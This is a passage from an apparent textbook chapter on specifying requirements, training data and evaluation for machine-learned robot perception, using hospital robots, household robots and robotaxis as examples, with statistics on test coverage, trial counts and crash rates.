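Waymo owns its cars and decides where they go, so it could change the limits for 3,791 of them in a day. With a household robot, the owner decides where it goes, not the maker. The manual may restrict the robot to dry, level floors and rooms without small children, but the maker can only assume that the owner will comply, much as Uber assumed that its employee would watch the road. No regulator approves the home's layout, and the owner can buy a dog or turn the study into a nursery without telling anyone.

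The maker can enforce a limit only if the robot can sense it. Robot vacuum cleaners, for example, use downward-facing sensors to detect the edge of a staircase. Enforcing a rule of "no small children in the room" would require a detector that can find a child under a blanket. Remote assistance is also harder to offer in a home, because many owners would not want a stranger looking through a camera in their bedroom.

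The owner knows some things that the maker doesn't. An owner who knows that the kitchen floor floods when the washing machine leaks can mark the kitchen as off limits on the robot's map. The robot could also ask before it enters a room that has changed, but an owner who is asked ten times a day will probably start agreeing without looking.

Stopping a robot safely takes as much care in a home as on a road. A robot that halts while holding a pan of hot oil leaves the oil at the height of a child's face, and a care robot helping someone out of a chair cannot safely let go halfway. The maker must plan for these cases in homes it has never seen, and the owner can put the robot in new surroundings at any time. A household robot therefore depends more than a robotaxi does on how well its training has prepared it for places its makers did not anticipate.

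## Deciding what training data to collect

The makers of a household robot cannot record every home in advance, so they have to choose what to record. A *data requirement* states what a training or test set must contain, in what proportions, and how people must label it. For the hospital robot's detector, one might read: "The training set contains at least 500 images of people lying on the floor. The images show at least 50 different people, and a quarter of the images come from each of four lighting levels. Annotators label everyone in the images as a person."

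Teams often start with an incomplete specification, perhaps only "detect people in the corridor", and leave collectors and annotators to work out the details. Collectors, who record the images, need a list of what must vary across them. If nobody mentions posture, they will record whoever passes on a weekday morning, and almost everyone will be upright. Annotators, who draw a box around each person and choose a label, need definitions so that they can decide, for example, whether two feet visible below a bed curtain count as a person.

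If collectors never record a patient on the floor, the detector's output for such a patient depends on whatever it learned from other images. Leaving the feet unmarked can be worse, because training usually treats everything outside the marked boxes as background, and each unmarked pair then trains the detector to classify feet as background.

### What counts as a pedestrian

WordNet, a database of English words, defines a pedestrian as a "person who travels by foot". Barzamini and Rahimi (2022), in *CADE*, object that this leaves out people who use wheelchairs or roller skates. It is also unclear whether the definition covers someone riding a scooter with one foot on the board. The woman in Tempe was travelling on foot while pushing a bicycle, but Uber's software never classified her as a pedestrian.

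No dictionary can settle these cases, because the right label depends on what the robot will do with it. The hospital robot must never run into a person, so its makers might decide as follows:

| In the image | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Patient in a wheelchair | Person, with the chair inside the box | The footrests stick out in front of the patient |
| Child on a toy scooter | Person, marked as fast | The robot must stop for the child, who moves faster than a walker |
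| Person on a poster | Picture of a person | The robot would otherwise stop at the poster on every trip |
| Nurse reflected in a glass door | Reflection | Nobody is standing at that spot |
| Feet below a bed curtain | Person | Their owner may step out |
| Training dummy on the floor | Person | It looks like a patient, and a needless stop costs little |

A robot that greets visitors at the entrance would need a different answer for the dummy.

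Rahimi (2019), in *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, proposed that engineers specify such concepts explicitly and then check their data against the result. Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-level semantic web*, tried this for "pedestrian":

1. They gathered words that often appear near "pedestrian" in books, or that online dictionaries relate to it. This gave 1,207 different words.
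2. They kept the 303 that people use most similarly to "pedestrian", according to a numerical measure.
3. They searched Twitter for "pedestrian" together with these words and collected 1.3 million posts.
4. Software extracted short statements from the posts, such as "bus hit wheelchair".
5. They joined the most relevant statements into a network of 78 terms with 339 links.

"Wheelchair" was in the network but missing from four of the five image collections of people that the researchers examined. They added 608 images of wheelchair users to the training data of YOLO, a widely used object detector, and tested it on 106 other images. It found 94 per cent of the wheelchair users, up from 87 per cent, and 76 per cent of its detections were correct, up from 15 per cent.

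Part of this gain may come from a change in how the correct box was defined. The original detector had learned to draw a box around the person alone, but in this test the correct box enclosed both the person and the chair, and a box that overlapped too little with the correct one counted as wrong. Barzamini and colleagues also prepared a version of the data with separate boxes for person and chair. Annotators told to "include wheelchair users" must therefore still decide whether the person's box should include the chair.

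In *CADE*, Barzamini and Rahimi automated more of the process. Their software sorted text from encyclopaedias and web pages into topics related to pedestrians, then checked which topics appeared in three collections of street images. The collections lacked 48 per cent of the topics, including those on walking disabilities.

The 48 per cent is probably too high as a measure of what matters, and it is not a share of real pedestrians. One topic contained the words "Brownian", "Markov" and "diffusion", which Barzamini and Rahimi took to be about people who walk unpredictably, but the words come from the mathematics of random walks. In their own evaluation, only about 75 per cent of the topics were relevant. The gap in walking disabilities is more credible because it agrees with the earlier finding about wheelchairs.

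Searching text in this way can add cases that people write about to the collectors' list. It helps the annotators less, because they still need someone to decide whether a person on a scooter counts as a pedestrian.

### What engineers use instead of a specification

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people for 60 to 90 minutes each. Eight worked at five companies in fields such as cars and telecommunications, and two were academics with industry experience. The interviews yielded 17 challenges in six groups:

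- missing guidelines for selecting data
- unclear design domains
- unsuitable safety standards
- models whose decisions nobody can explain
- missing conditions for runtime checks
- the computing load that monitors add

Six of the ten said they lacked requirements for how varied the data should be, or criteria for when a dataset was complete. One had agreed with colleagues to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked, "What does that mean?" Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. A team with 99 hours of sunshine and one hour of drizzle has recorded varying weather, but its detector may still fail in a storm.

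Instead of such requirements, the interviewees described selection habits that had developed over time without proper documentation. Sometimes the available data determined the design domain, when the design domain should have determined which data to collect. If the makers of a hospital robot worked this way, they would promise night-time operation only if they happened to have night-time recordings. This is safer than promising it without any, but the hospital may need the robot most at night.

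Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, held seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies who worked on systems that cars use to perceive their surroundings. The interviewees found it hard to write requirements in advance and relied on scenarios, operational design domains, simulation and testing. One said that a team would start with rough requirements and learn through real-world testing how the car should behave.

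The ODD gave them a checklist for their data. A team can sort its recordings by the conditions in the ODD, see which are scarce, and select more recordings made at night or in snow if the model does badly in those conditions. Even a clear request can be hard to fulfil. For example, few recordings contain animals, and someone has to find them. Deciding how much variety is enough within a category is harder still. One participant asked, "Have I covered not just enough children, but also enough variety of children?"

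Another participant described deriving high-level requirements from a database of scenarios recorded on real roads. This is reasonable for common situations but circular for rare ones. If no recording contains a situation, the database will not produce a requirement for it, so nobody will record it.

More recent interviews describe similar problems. For *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research organisations. The companies kept version-controlled labelling guidelines and revised them with feedback, but one interviewee called the definition of annotation requirements "mostly an ad hoc process" that develops during data collection. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) concludes from 16 interviews that requirements often change faster than their documentation.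 For example, when a system that detected objects starts to predict their paths, people begin to expect a certain accuracy and reaction time but may not write these expectations down.

The agreement between these four studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers at the same two universities in Gothenburg led all of them and most of the interviewees worked on cars. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) provides a different kind of evidence. It followed a single project for 15 months as a team built a text classifier for the public sector. The team had formalised only 40 per cent of the 95 requirements and criteria that the researchers reconstructed. A text classifier is very different from a robot, but the result suggests that somebody already knows many of the missing requirements. The hospital robot's makers could easily ask the ward nurses what they have seen on the corridor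 floor.

### When annotators disagree

Annotators label thousands of images and can interpret the same instruction differently. People interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues mentioned uncertainty about whether a construction worker is a pedestrian, and different interpretations of an instruction to mark only the visible parts of an object. If a trolley hides a nurse's legs, one annotator might end the bounding box at the top of the trolley and another might extend it to the floor. A detector trained on both kinds of box gets inconsistent information about where people's feet are, which the robot needs to judge how far away those people are.

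In the interviews by Habibullah and colleagues, the disagreement was over an instruction for annotators to label whether another vehicle was in the car's own lane. During a lane change, it is unclear which lane is the car's own. The instruction had seemed complete to people who were thinking of cars that stay in their lanes.

Longer guidelines settle more cases, but annotators find them harder to remember and apply. One interviewee told Saeeda and colleagues that correcting labelling errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labelling properly at the start.

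Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, propose that the company that needs the data and the company that labels them first agree on the purpose, the operating conditions, the list of labels and the procedure for checking quality. They then write individual rules of three types. For the hospital robot, these might be:

- **Standard:** draw a box around the visible parts of every person.
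- **Edge case:** if only the feet are visible below a curtain, label them as a person.
- **Exception:** if the image comes from outside the building, do not label it.

Peng and colleagues compared their method with 18 known types of labelling error and tried it on a case from the car industry. They call this evaluation preliminary, but a team using the template at least has to look for edge cases before labelling starts.

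Annotators will still disagree about some images because the images are ambiguous. A dark shape at the end of a corridor may be a crouching person or a laundry bag. Outvoting the annotator who thought it was a person would hide this uncertainty. The team could add a "possibly a person" label and have the robot slow down whenever it applies that label.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose the makers of the hospital robot have settled their definition of a person and now list what must vary:

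| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Posture | Standing, walking, sitting, crouching, kneeling, lying | 6 |
| Lighting | Daylight, full lamps, night lamps, almost dark | 4 |
| Mobility aid in use or beside the person | None, stick, crutches, walking frame, wheelchair | 5 |
| Floor | Pale vinyl, dark vinyl, carpet | 3 |
| Part of the body hidden from view | None, up to a third, up to two thirds, more | 4 |

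This gives 6 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 1,440 combinations. With 20 different people in each, the collectors would have to stage 28,800 images.

They can save most of this work by covering pairs of values instead, so that every posture appears at least once with every lighting level, mobility aid, floor and so on. There are 191 such pairs, but one image covers ten of them. The minimum is 30 combinations, because six postures and five mobility aids form 30 pairs and each combination contains only one of these. With 20 people in each combination, they need about 600 images.

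The shorter plan can miss a harmful combination of three values. For example, it might include someone lying on pale vinyl in daylight, someone lying on carpet under night lamps, and someone standing on pale vinyl under night lamps, but not a patient who has fallen on pale vinyl under night lamps. The detector may handle all three included cases, because in each image the light, the contrast with the floor or the upright shape makes the person easier to detect, but an image of the fallen patient has none of these cues.

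Posture, lighting and floor alone form 72 triples. Each combination contains only one of them, so 30 combinations miss at least 42. Covering every triple across all five factors would take at least 120 combinations. The team can use fewer combinations by covering all pairs and adding only the triples it has reason to worry about.

Even the full set of 1,440 varies only the factors on the list. The makers would have to stage most falls, since they cannot wait for patients to faint. If they ask nurses to lie on the floor, everyone in these images will be wearing a uniform, and the detector will have no example of a person on the floor in a hospital gown. Adding clothing as a sixth factor with three values would triple the full set to 4,320 but leave the minimum for pairs at 30. Once somebody has thought of another factor, covering its pairs therefore adds little work.

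A factor that nobody listed gets into the data only by chance, but collectors can improve the odds by recording many people on ordinary days. If one person in 50 wears a gown, recording 600 people this way should capture about 12 gowns, while recording ten colleagues in one afternoon will probably capture none. It therefore makes sense to combine a planned set with unstaged recordings made at different times and by different people.

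### Which variation helps a robot arm

The same question arises for robots that handle objects, but their training examples take more effort to collect. Many robot arms learn by imitation. A person steers the arm through a task, and a model learns to produce similar movements from the camera images. Each demonstration takes a person's time, so makers need to know which kind of variation is worth demonstrating.

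Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) studied eight factors in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*. Five were visual: table texture, lighting, camera position, distracting objects and background. The other three were table height, object position and the robot's starting position.

To judge the value of more lighting data, for instance, they took the demonstrations with varied lighting out of the training set and put them back in steps. At each step they trained a new model and measured how often it succeeded under unfamiliar conditions. They then fitted a curve to the results:

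success rate ≈ 1 − a(n + m)ᵇ

Here *n* is the number of demonstrations that vary the factor, and *m* is the number of other demonstrations. The fit gives a positive *a* and a negative *b*. The subtracted term shrinks as *n* grows, so success rises towards 1, with each further demonstration adding less.

In an invented example, a robot has 100 demonstrations and succeeds about half the time. Its failure rate after *n* demonstrations is *an*^*b*, with *a* = 2 and *b* = −0.3 for lighting, and *a* = 0.8 and *b* = −0.1 for table height. Another 100 demonstrations with varied lighting would raise success to about 59 per cent, but another 100 with varied table height would raise it only to about 53 per cent, so the team should spend its money on lighting.

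Zha and colleagues usually combined the factors in pairs to save work, and gave all the extra demonstrations to the pair whose curve promised the largest gain. They compared this with three other ways of spending the same budget. In simulation, the average success rates over five tasks were:

| Where the extra demonstrations went | 20 extra | 100 extra |
|---|---|---|
| The pair of factors with the most promising curve | 54.9% | 66.9% |
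| The factor with the lowest success rate so far | 50.8% | 58.5% |
| All factors equally | 48.1% | 55.4% |
| Re-Mix, an existing method for weighting data | 45.0% | 47.2% |

Giving more data to the factor with the worst results did less well on average than using the curves, since more demonstrations may hardly improve that factor. The advantage of the curves also depended on the task. When the robot only had to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, 100 extra demonstrations gave nearly the same result under all four methods.

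On a real robot arm, the curves led to success rates up to 26 per cent higher than the best alternative. Each model had only about 15 trials, so a few lucky or unlucky attempts could account for much of the difference.

For three of the real tasks, training started from π0, a model pretrained on a large collection of robot data. Visual variation helped most in all three. Putting a computer mouse in a drawer improved most with varied table textures and lighting, while one version of towel folding improved most with varied camera positions and distracting objects. Adding more robot or object positions helped little, apparently because the existing demonstrations covered them well.

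When Zha and colleagues added 100 demonstrations for the mouse task, concentrating them on the best pair of factors gave 66.7 per cent success, while spreading them over all the factors in proportion to the expected gains gave 33.3 per cent. In the simulated pick-and-place task, where the factors mattered about equally, spreading the demonstrations worked better. A team therefore has to measure its priorities for its own robot and task rather than copy them from another.

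Measuring takes 10 to 20 robot trials for each model and factor. Zha and colleagues also tested a method that needs no trials. It compares the model's internal representation of the new scenes with that of the training scenes, and it usually worked almost as well.

The test scenes in these experiments combined several unfamiliar conditions, but a new table texture and a moved camera are much smaller changes than a stranger's kitchen. Zha and colleagues did not treat rooms or types of object to be grasped as factors, so their results do not show how many homes or kinds of cup a maker should include in the training data. Variety in objects matters for grasping as well as vision. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a robot that recognises a new cup may still not have learned how to grip it. A scaling curve also cannot reveal a factor that the researchers did not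 list, such as whether a cup is wet.

### Turning failures into data

Makers can also let the robot's own failures tell them what to collect. In outline, the process works like this:

1. The robot fails, and a person or a monitor notices.
2. The makers save the recording and work out the cause.
3. They collect and label more examples of the same kind.
4. They retrain the model, test it and install it on the robots.

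This can add factors that nobody had listed. If the robot bumps into a patient in a pale gown, clothing goes on the list.

Working out why a robot failed can be difficult. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot may have used an outdated estimate of the cup's position, chosen an unsuitable grip or moved too late. Collecting more pictures of cups would not help if the robot moved too late.

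After a failure, the makers may also change the definition of a label. If they decide only after an incident that feet below a curtain count as a person, they have to find and relabel the feet in their old images, or the old labels will contradict the new ones. An interviewee at a labelling company told Saeeda and colleagues that when a client wanted a new property labelled, finished batches went back for correction.

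The main weakness is that the process corrects only the failures somebody notices. Suppose the detector misses a patient on the floor but the robot happens to pass half a metre away. There is no collision and no emergency stop, and the robot's log shows an empty corridor. If the detector instead mistakes a coat stand for a person, the robot stops and a nurse complains.

The new data can therefore be lopsided. Suppose the detector produces 200 false alarms and misses 20 people in a month, and the staff notice 90 per cent of the false alarms but only 5 per cent of the misses. The makers receive 180 examples of things that are not people and one example of a person the detector missed. Retraining on these could make the detector less likely to report anyone, including the patient on the floor. Staff would then complain less, and the robot would seem to have improved even if it missed more people.

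Makers can look for unnoticed failures by comparing sensors, for example by searching for moments when a laser scanner registered an obstacle but the camera's detector reported nothing. They can also search for people whom the detector first reported at very close range and check whether they were visible earlier. Monitors on the robot can save unusual images automatically, although Heyn and colleagues note that picking out the data a team needs is hard without a measure of variety.

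A person can also review randomly chosen recordings, which does not depend on any alarm. If the detector misses someone in one encounter out of 1,000, a reviewer who watches 500 encounters has only a 39 per cent chance of seeing even one miss. Watching about 3,000 encounters would raise the chance to 95 per cent. The reviewer also has to recognise the miss, and someone who doesn't count feet below a curtain as a person will record no error when the robot drives past the feet.

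## Judging a model against incomplete requirements

After training a detector, the hospital robot's makers run it on the test set and find that it gets, say, 98 per cent of the images right. The test set and the pass mark must both follow from the detector's requirement for this score to show that the detector meets it. If the makers chose a pass mark of 95 per cent because it sounded strict, and tested on leftover recordings, they can learn little from the score about whether the robot will run into anyone.

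### From a requirement to a pass mark

No test can show that a robot *never* runs into a person, so someone has to decide what collision rate is acceptable. Suppose the hospital estimates from its records that its robots will come across someone lying on the floor 20 times a year, and it will accept at most one collision with such a person in five years. That is one collision in 100 encounters, so if every miss causes a collision, the detector must find at least 99 per cent of people on the floor. The test images also have to match the task. The robot needs to detect a person from 2.5 metres away, and photographs of patients taken from one metre can't show whether the detector does that reliably.

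In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, Berry, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, proposes that the specification of an AI consists of the measures people use to evaluate it, the values of those measures they will accept, and the facts about its context they need to choose those values. For example, such a specification states how well a system must recognise stop signs without defining which images contain one.

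In Berry's example, 200 of 1,000 images contain a stop sign. A program returns 400 images, of which 190 really have one.

- *Recall*, the share of the signs that the program finds, is 190/200, or 95 per cent.
- *Precision*, the share of the returned images that are right, is 190/400, or 47.5 per cent.
- People who check the results have 60 per cent less to look through, 400 images instead of 1,000.

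The low precision is tolerable if a team only wants to collect training images, because people can throw out the wrong ones. In a driverless car, nobody has time to check. The car would keep stopping for signs that aren't there, and surprised drivers might hit it from behind.

Precision also depends on how common signs are where the program is used. The program wrongly returned 210 of the 800 images without a sign, or about 26 per cent. If only one image in 100 contained a sign, which is more realistic for a car's camera, the same error rate would bring precision below 4 per cent.

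Berry suggests that acceptable recall and precision are those of people doing the same task, which might be about 99 per cent for stop signs. Berry argues that a car that does at least as well will have no more accidents than a human driver. This does not follow, because equal recall means an equal number of misses, and some misses are more dangerous than others, such as missing a sign at a busy junction.

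### Rare cases in an average

Suppose the hospital robot's test set has 2,000 images, and ten of them show a person lying down. A detector that misses all ten loses only half a percentage point. Two models could then compare like this:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Images of people lying down | 0 of 10 right | 9 of 10 right |
| All other images | 1,960 of 1,990 right | 1,947 of 1,990 right |
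| Score | 98.0% | 97.8% |

A team that picks the model with the higher overall score will install Model A, which would run into every patient on the floor. The difference in overall scores comes from four images and could easily be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between none and nine out of ten for these patients.

Training tends to produce models like A. The National Academies report explains that statistical learning keeps the overall error rate low by improving results on common cases even when that worsens results on rare ones. A team that also judges the finished model by its average performance will not notice the worse results on rare cases.

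The team could address this by setting a separate pass mark for people on the floor, such as the 99 per cent derived from the hospital's tolerance for collisions. To calculate a separate score, they need images labelled by posture, which they will have only if somebody thought posture might matter.

### Models with equal scores

Suppose the makers train the same network twice on the same images, changing only the random numbers from which training starts. Both models score 98 per cent, but only one finds people on the floor. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data.

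In an underspecified procedure, the data don't determine whether the model uses a good cue or a bad one, so the choice depends on something arbitrary, like the random starting numbers. A misleading pattern in the data, such as the snow in the photographs of bears, is a different problem, because any well-trained model would fit the training data better by using it.

To detect the problem, D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of models that differed only in such arbitrary details and compared them on *stress tests*, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test score does not cover. If all the models get worse by the same amount, the training data probably do not match the new conditions. If their results spread out, the procedure is underspecified. They found evidence of this in every application they examined, including computer vision, medical imaging and language processing. They used three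 types of stress test:

| Type | What it compares | Example for the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Results for different groups within the test set | People standing, sitting and lying down |
| Shifted | Results on data that differ from the training data in a specific way | The same corridors under night lamps |
| Contrastive | Answers to one input before and after a change | One image of a person on the floor, with the uniform edited into a hospital gown |

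*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) calculates how often researchers in medical imaging would wrongly conclude that one method beats another. With an assumed underspecification strength of 0.01, claims based on a difference of about one percentage point are very likely to be false, whatever the size of the test set. A bigger test set gives a more exact measurement of the two trained models, but each is only one of many that its method could have produced. The strength of the effect in practice is uncertain, and the paper calls for large experiments to measure it.

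*A 6 or a 9?* (2025) tries to use this variety by building ensembles, groups of models that answer together, from models that perform about equally well. The hospital robot could slow down whenever the models in an ensemble disagree about what is on the floor. This would help in the two-detector example, but not if every model had missed the patient.

The makers also have to repeat their stress tests every time they retrain. A new version with the same overall score may no longer find people on the floor, even if nobody changed the images of them.

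### What a small test can rule out

Suppose a third model finds all ten people lying down. If it would miss a share *p* of such people in the long run, the chance of finding *n* of them in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The makers can rule out a miss rate with 95 per cent confidence if a run this good would happen less than 5 per cent of the time at that rate. The highest rate they cannot rule out is therefore the solution of

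(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Successes without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A detector that scores ten out of ten could thus still miss a quarter of the patients on the floor. To show that it meets the 99 per cent mark, the makers need 299 images without a miss, or about 470 with one miss. The images must also be independent. If all 299 come from one video of one nurse on one floor, they are closer to a single trial than to 299. The bound applies only to the kinds of encounter in the test, while the Good-Turing estimate addresses how often the robot will meet new kinds.

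The best-known figure for driverless cars comes from the same calculation. In 2016, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Treating each mile as a trial, the number of miles is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

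A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years for this. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the cars' true death rate were 20 per cent below that of human drivers, they would need to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the difference.

Fleets are now much larger. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and at about 50 million miles a quarter it must have passed 275 million in July. That does not prove the point about deaths, because the formula applies only if nobody died and the cars' failure rate stayed the same, and Waymo's total combines many software releases. The company does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison.

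The mileage is enough to judge more common kinds of harm. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20 per cent improvement in the rate of reported injuries. Waymo's 95 per cent reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths is far larger. It had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, and chance cannot plausibly explain that gap.

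### Trials of general-purpose robots

Trials of a robot arm accumulate much more slowly than miles driven by a car, because someone often has to put the objects back after each attempt. Researchers test the arm's *policy*, the learned component that turns camera images and instructions into movements. According to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), researchers typically compare policies on only 20 to 30 real trials.

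Suppose one policy succeeds in 15 of 25 trials and another in 20 of 25. The second policy's success rate is 20 percentage points higher, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 points worse to 45 points better. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of the field, quotes a warning of "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

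*VoLo* (2026), on robots that carry out long tasks, used an even smaller test, running each method three times per task and pooling the results. It took the difference between two methods' success rates on each task, then flipped the signs of these differences at random to see how large an average difference chance would produce. This works because, if the methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test is a sound way to show that one method is better across a set of tasks, but it cannot show that the robot is reliable at any particular task.

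A team at the Toyota Research Institute ran much larger trials for *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). The team trained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned them on individual tasks, and compared them with single-task policies trained from scratch. It ran 1,800 trials on real robots, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. In simulation, it generally ran 200 per combination.

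The real trials were randomised and blind, meaning the people running them did not know which policy they were watching. In the procedure described in *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), the operator sets out the objects in a fixed starting arrangement, and every policy attempts the task from it, in random order, before the operator sets up the next one. If the light fades or the gripper wears out during the day, the change affects all the policies about equally.

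In Toyota's simulation tests, the fine-tuned policies were significantly better than the single-task policies on three of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions, and on ten of the 16 when the team changed the conditions. A team that tested only under normal conditions would have missed most of the advantage.

The averages also did not show that one fine-tuned policy succeeded in only a third of its runs at turning a cup upside down, while both alternatives did substantially better. In 89 of 200 runs, the robot never left its starting position, though this did not happen under the changed conditions. Retraining might remove the fault or produce a different one. The confidence intervals do not account for this because they describe the performance of each trained policy, not the variation between training runs.

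These trials show which policy is better, but not whether either is good enough to use in a home kitchen. The Toyota team made the tasks difficult, aiming for success rates near 50 per cent, where differences between policies are easiest to see. An easier arrangement of the objects would have raised every score. In Berry's terms, the trials provide excellent measures, but whoever wants to use the robot has to specify the acceptable values and the context.

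*RoboArena* (2025) widens the range of settings by having a decentralised network of evaluators compare policies in pairs. It ran hundreds of double-blind comparisons at seven institutions. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* criticises it for reporting neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. Pairwise comparison also only ranks policies, so a poor policy can beat worse ones.

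### Varying the conditions

A general-purpose policy has to cope with new objects, rooms, instructions and sometimes robot bodies. *X2Real* (2026) argues that an overall success rate on a few fixed tasks cannot show whether it does. Researchers can instead start from conditions in which the robot does well and change one factor at a time. If success falls from 90 to 60 per cent when they change only the table's height, they know the new height caused the drop.

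The Toyota team tested two kinds of change separately in its real trials. Its policies without fine-tuning did about as well as the single-task policies when the objects were different, but worse when the robot's workstation changed. One combined score would have obscured this difference. But changing one factor at a time cannot reveal failures that occur only when several factors change together, such as the fallen patient on a pale floor at night, and testing every combination takes too many trials.

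*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a program to choose which combination of factors to test next, based on which result would be most informative. To check the method, the researchers ran more than 700 real trials on each of three tasks. With a limit of 100 trials, the program typically saved 20 to 40 trials compared with choosing at random.

Simulation can supply more trials, but its results need correcting. Suppose a policy succeeds in 82 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs. Researchers repeat 40 of these runs on a real robot and find that the 40 succeeded 80 per cent of the time in simulation but 65 per cent in reality. They subtract this 15-point difference from the 82 per cent and estimate real success at 67 per cent. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, one such method reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter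 if simulated and real results agree closely from run to run, but gives no reduction if they are unrelated.

### Searching for failures

Instead of estimating how often a robot fails, makers can have a program look for failures. For the hospital robot, such a search could work as follows:

1. The makers build a simulated corridor with adjustable settings, such as people's postures and positions, the lighting and the floor.
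2. The program chooses some settings and runs the simulated robot.
3. A scoring rule turns the run into a number, for instance the smallest distance between the robot and a person.
4. The program tries settings similar to those with the worst scores, and repeats the process thousands of times.

A search like this might find the fallen patient on the pale floor even if nobody had suspected that combination, which is its main advantage over a list of test cases. But the program is designed to concentrate on bad conditions, so 40 failures in 1,000 runs would not mean that the failure will happen 4 per cent of the time.

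The search can find only what its scoring rule counts as a failure. A robot that parks in front of the doors an emergency team needs gets an excellent score because it stays well away from everyone. That score doesn't lead the program to try similar settings, and nobody looks at the run. Under the same rule, a robotaxi that drives past a school bus with its stop arm out passes the test as long as it keeps its distance from the children. A rule that only recorded whether a collision occurred would have given the Cruise car in San Francisco the same score whether it remained stopped afterwards or dragged the woman 20 feet.

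Gao and colleagues point out that a household robot can make all the right movements for washing a cup without getting it clean, so cleanliness needs its own observable criterion. A scoring rule can also count failures that would not matter to a user. In the Toyota trials, policies turned a mug the right way up more often in reality than in simulation, probably because the simulation stopped every run at a time limit. When the team applied the same limit to the real runs, the success rate was similarly low.

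Makers can add rules about doors, stop arms and clean cups, but somebody has to think of each rule first. They can also ask nurses to watch a random sample of the runs with *good* scores and point out anything they would not want in their ward. This would probably reveal the blocked doors, and the makers could then add them to the scoring rule and search again.

### Outcome statistics instead of requirements

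Crash statistics include every situation the cars met, including those nobody had listed, so all this effort may seem unnecessary if the robot's real-world record is good. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that the technology "should be judged by consistent data collected over millions of miles" rather than by a single viral video or isolated incident.

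The data are impressive, and they do not come only from Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. Robotaxi companies have to report even trivial contacts, so the IIHS counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports that only 22 per cent of the 736 reported incidents met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68 per cent lower than the rate for human drivers in the same places, which was 4.06 per million miles.

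This is strong evidence that replacing human drivers with these cars reduced crashes where Waymo operated. But it cannot replace requirements, partly because someone still has to choose which outcomes to count. Waymo knew of no collisions from the behaviour behind its school bus recall, so the fault did not affect the crash rate. A car that holds up an ambulance without touching it doesn't affect the crash rate either. To cover these events in the statistics, someone has to set requirements that cars must not pass stopped school buses or block ambulances.

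A system with a good average can also have a serious fault. If Waymo's cars had had a fault like Cruise's, it would have caused about 27 collisions in their 271 million miles, at the highest rate Cruise estimated. Even if every collision had injured someone, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would have fallen only from 82 per cent to just under 80 per cent.

Crash rates also differ between cities, which the averages don't show. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that, in the IIHS study, Waymo's cars had 76 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin they had slightly more, though the sample was small. The study itself, *Rise of the machines*, limits its conclusions to the driverless cars it examined.

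Outcome statistics also come too late for deciding whether a new release should go on the road. At Waymo's present mileage, the whole fleet would have to drive a new release for nearly four weeks without a serious crash before the formula for failure-free trials put the release's serious-crash rate below the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. If the release is dangerous, people get hurt in the meantime. Waymo decides beforehand whether a release is safe enough, using a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. It uses the crash comparison afterwards to check its work.

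Engineers can still use a good record of outcomes to correct the requirements. If cars pass every test but crash more often than before, the tests are missing something. If cars regularly break a rule and a large, relevant record shows no harm, the rule may be too strict.

Makers of household robots have no human benchmark to beat. States record how many miles people drive and how often they crash, but nobody keeps comparable records of how many pans of hot oil people carry across their kitchens and how many they spill. Until somebody does, these makers depend even more on requirements they write before the robot enters a home.

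## Documenting requirements from the whole robot down to its data

A hospital can ask for a robot that never runs into a person, but to train a detector, engineers also need to know from what distance it has to find people, how often it may miss them, and which images to collect. They therefore rewrite the requirement for smaller and smaller parts of the robot until each team has something it can build and test.

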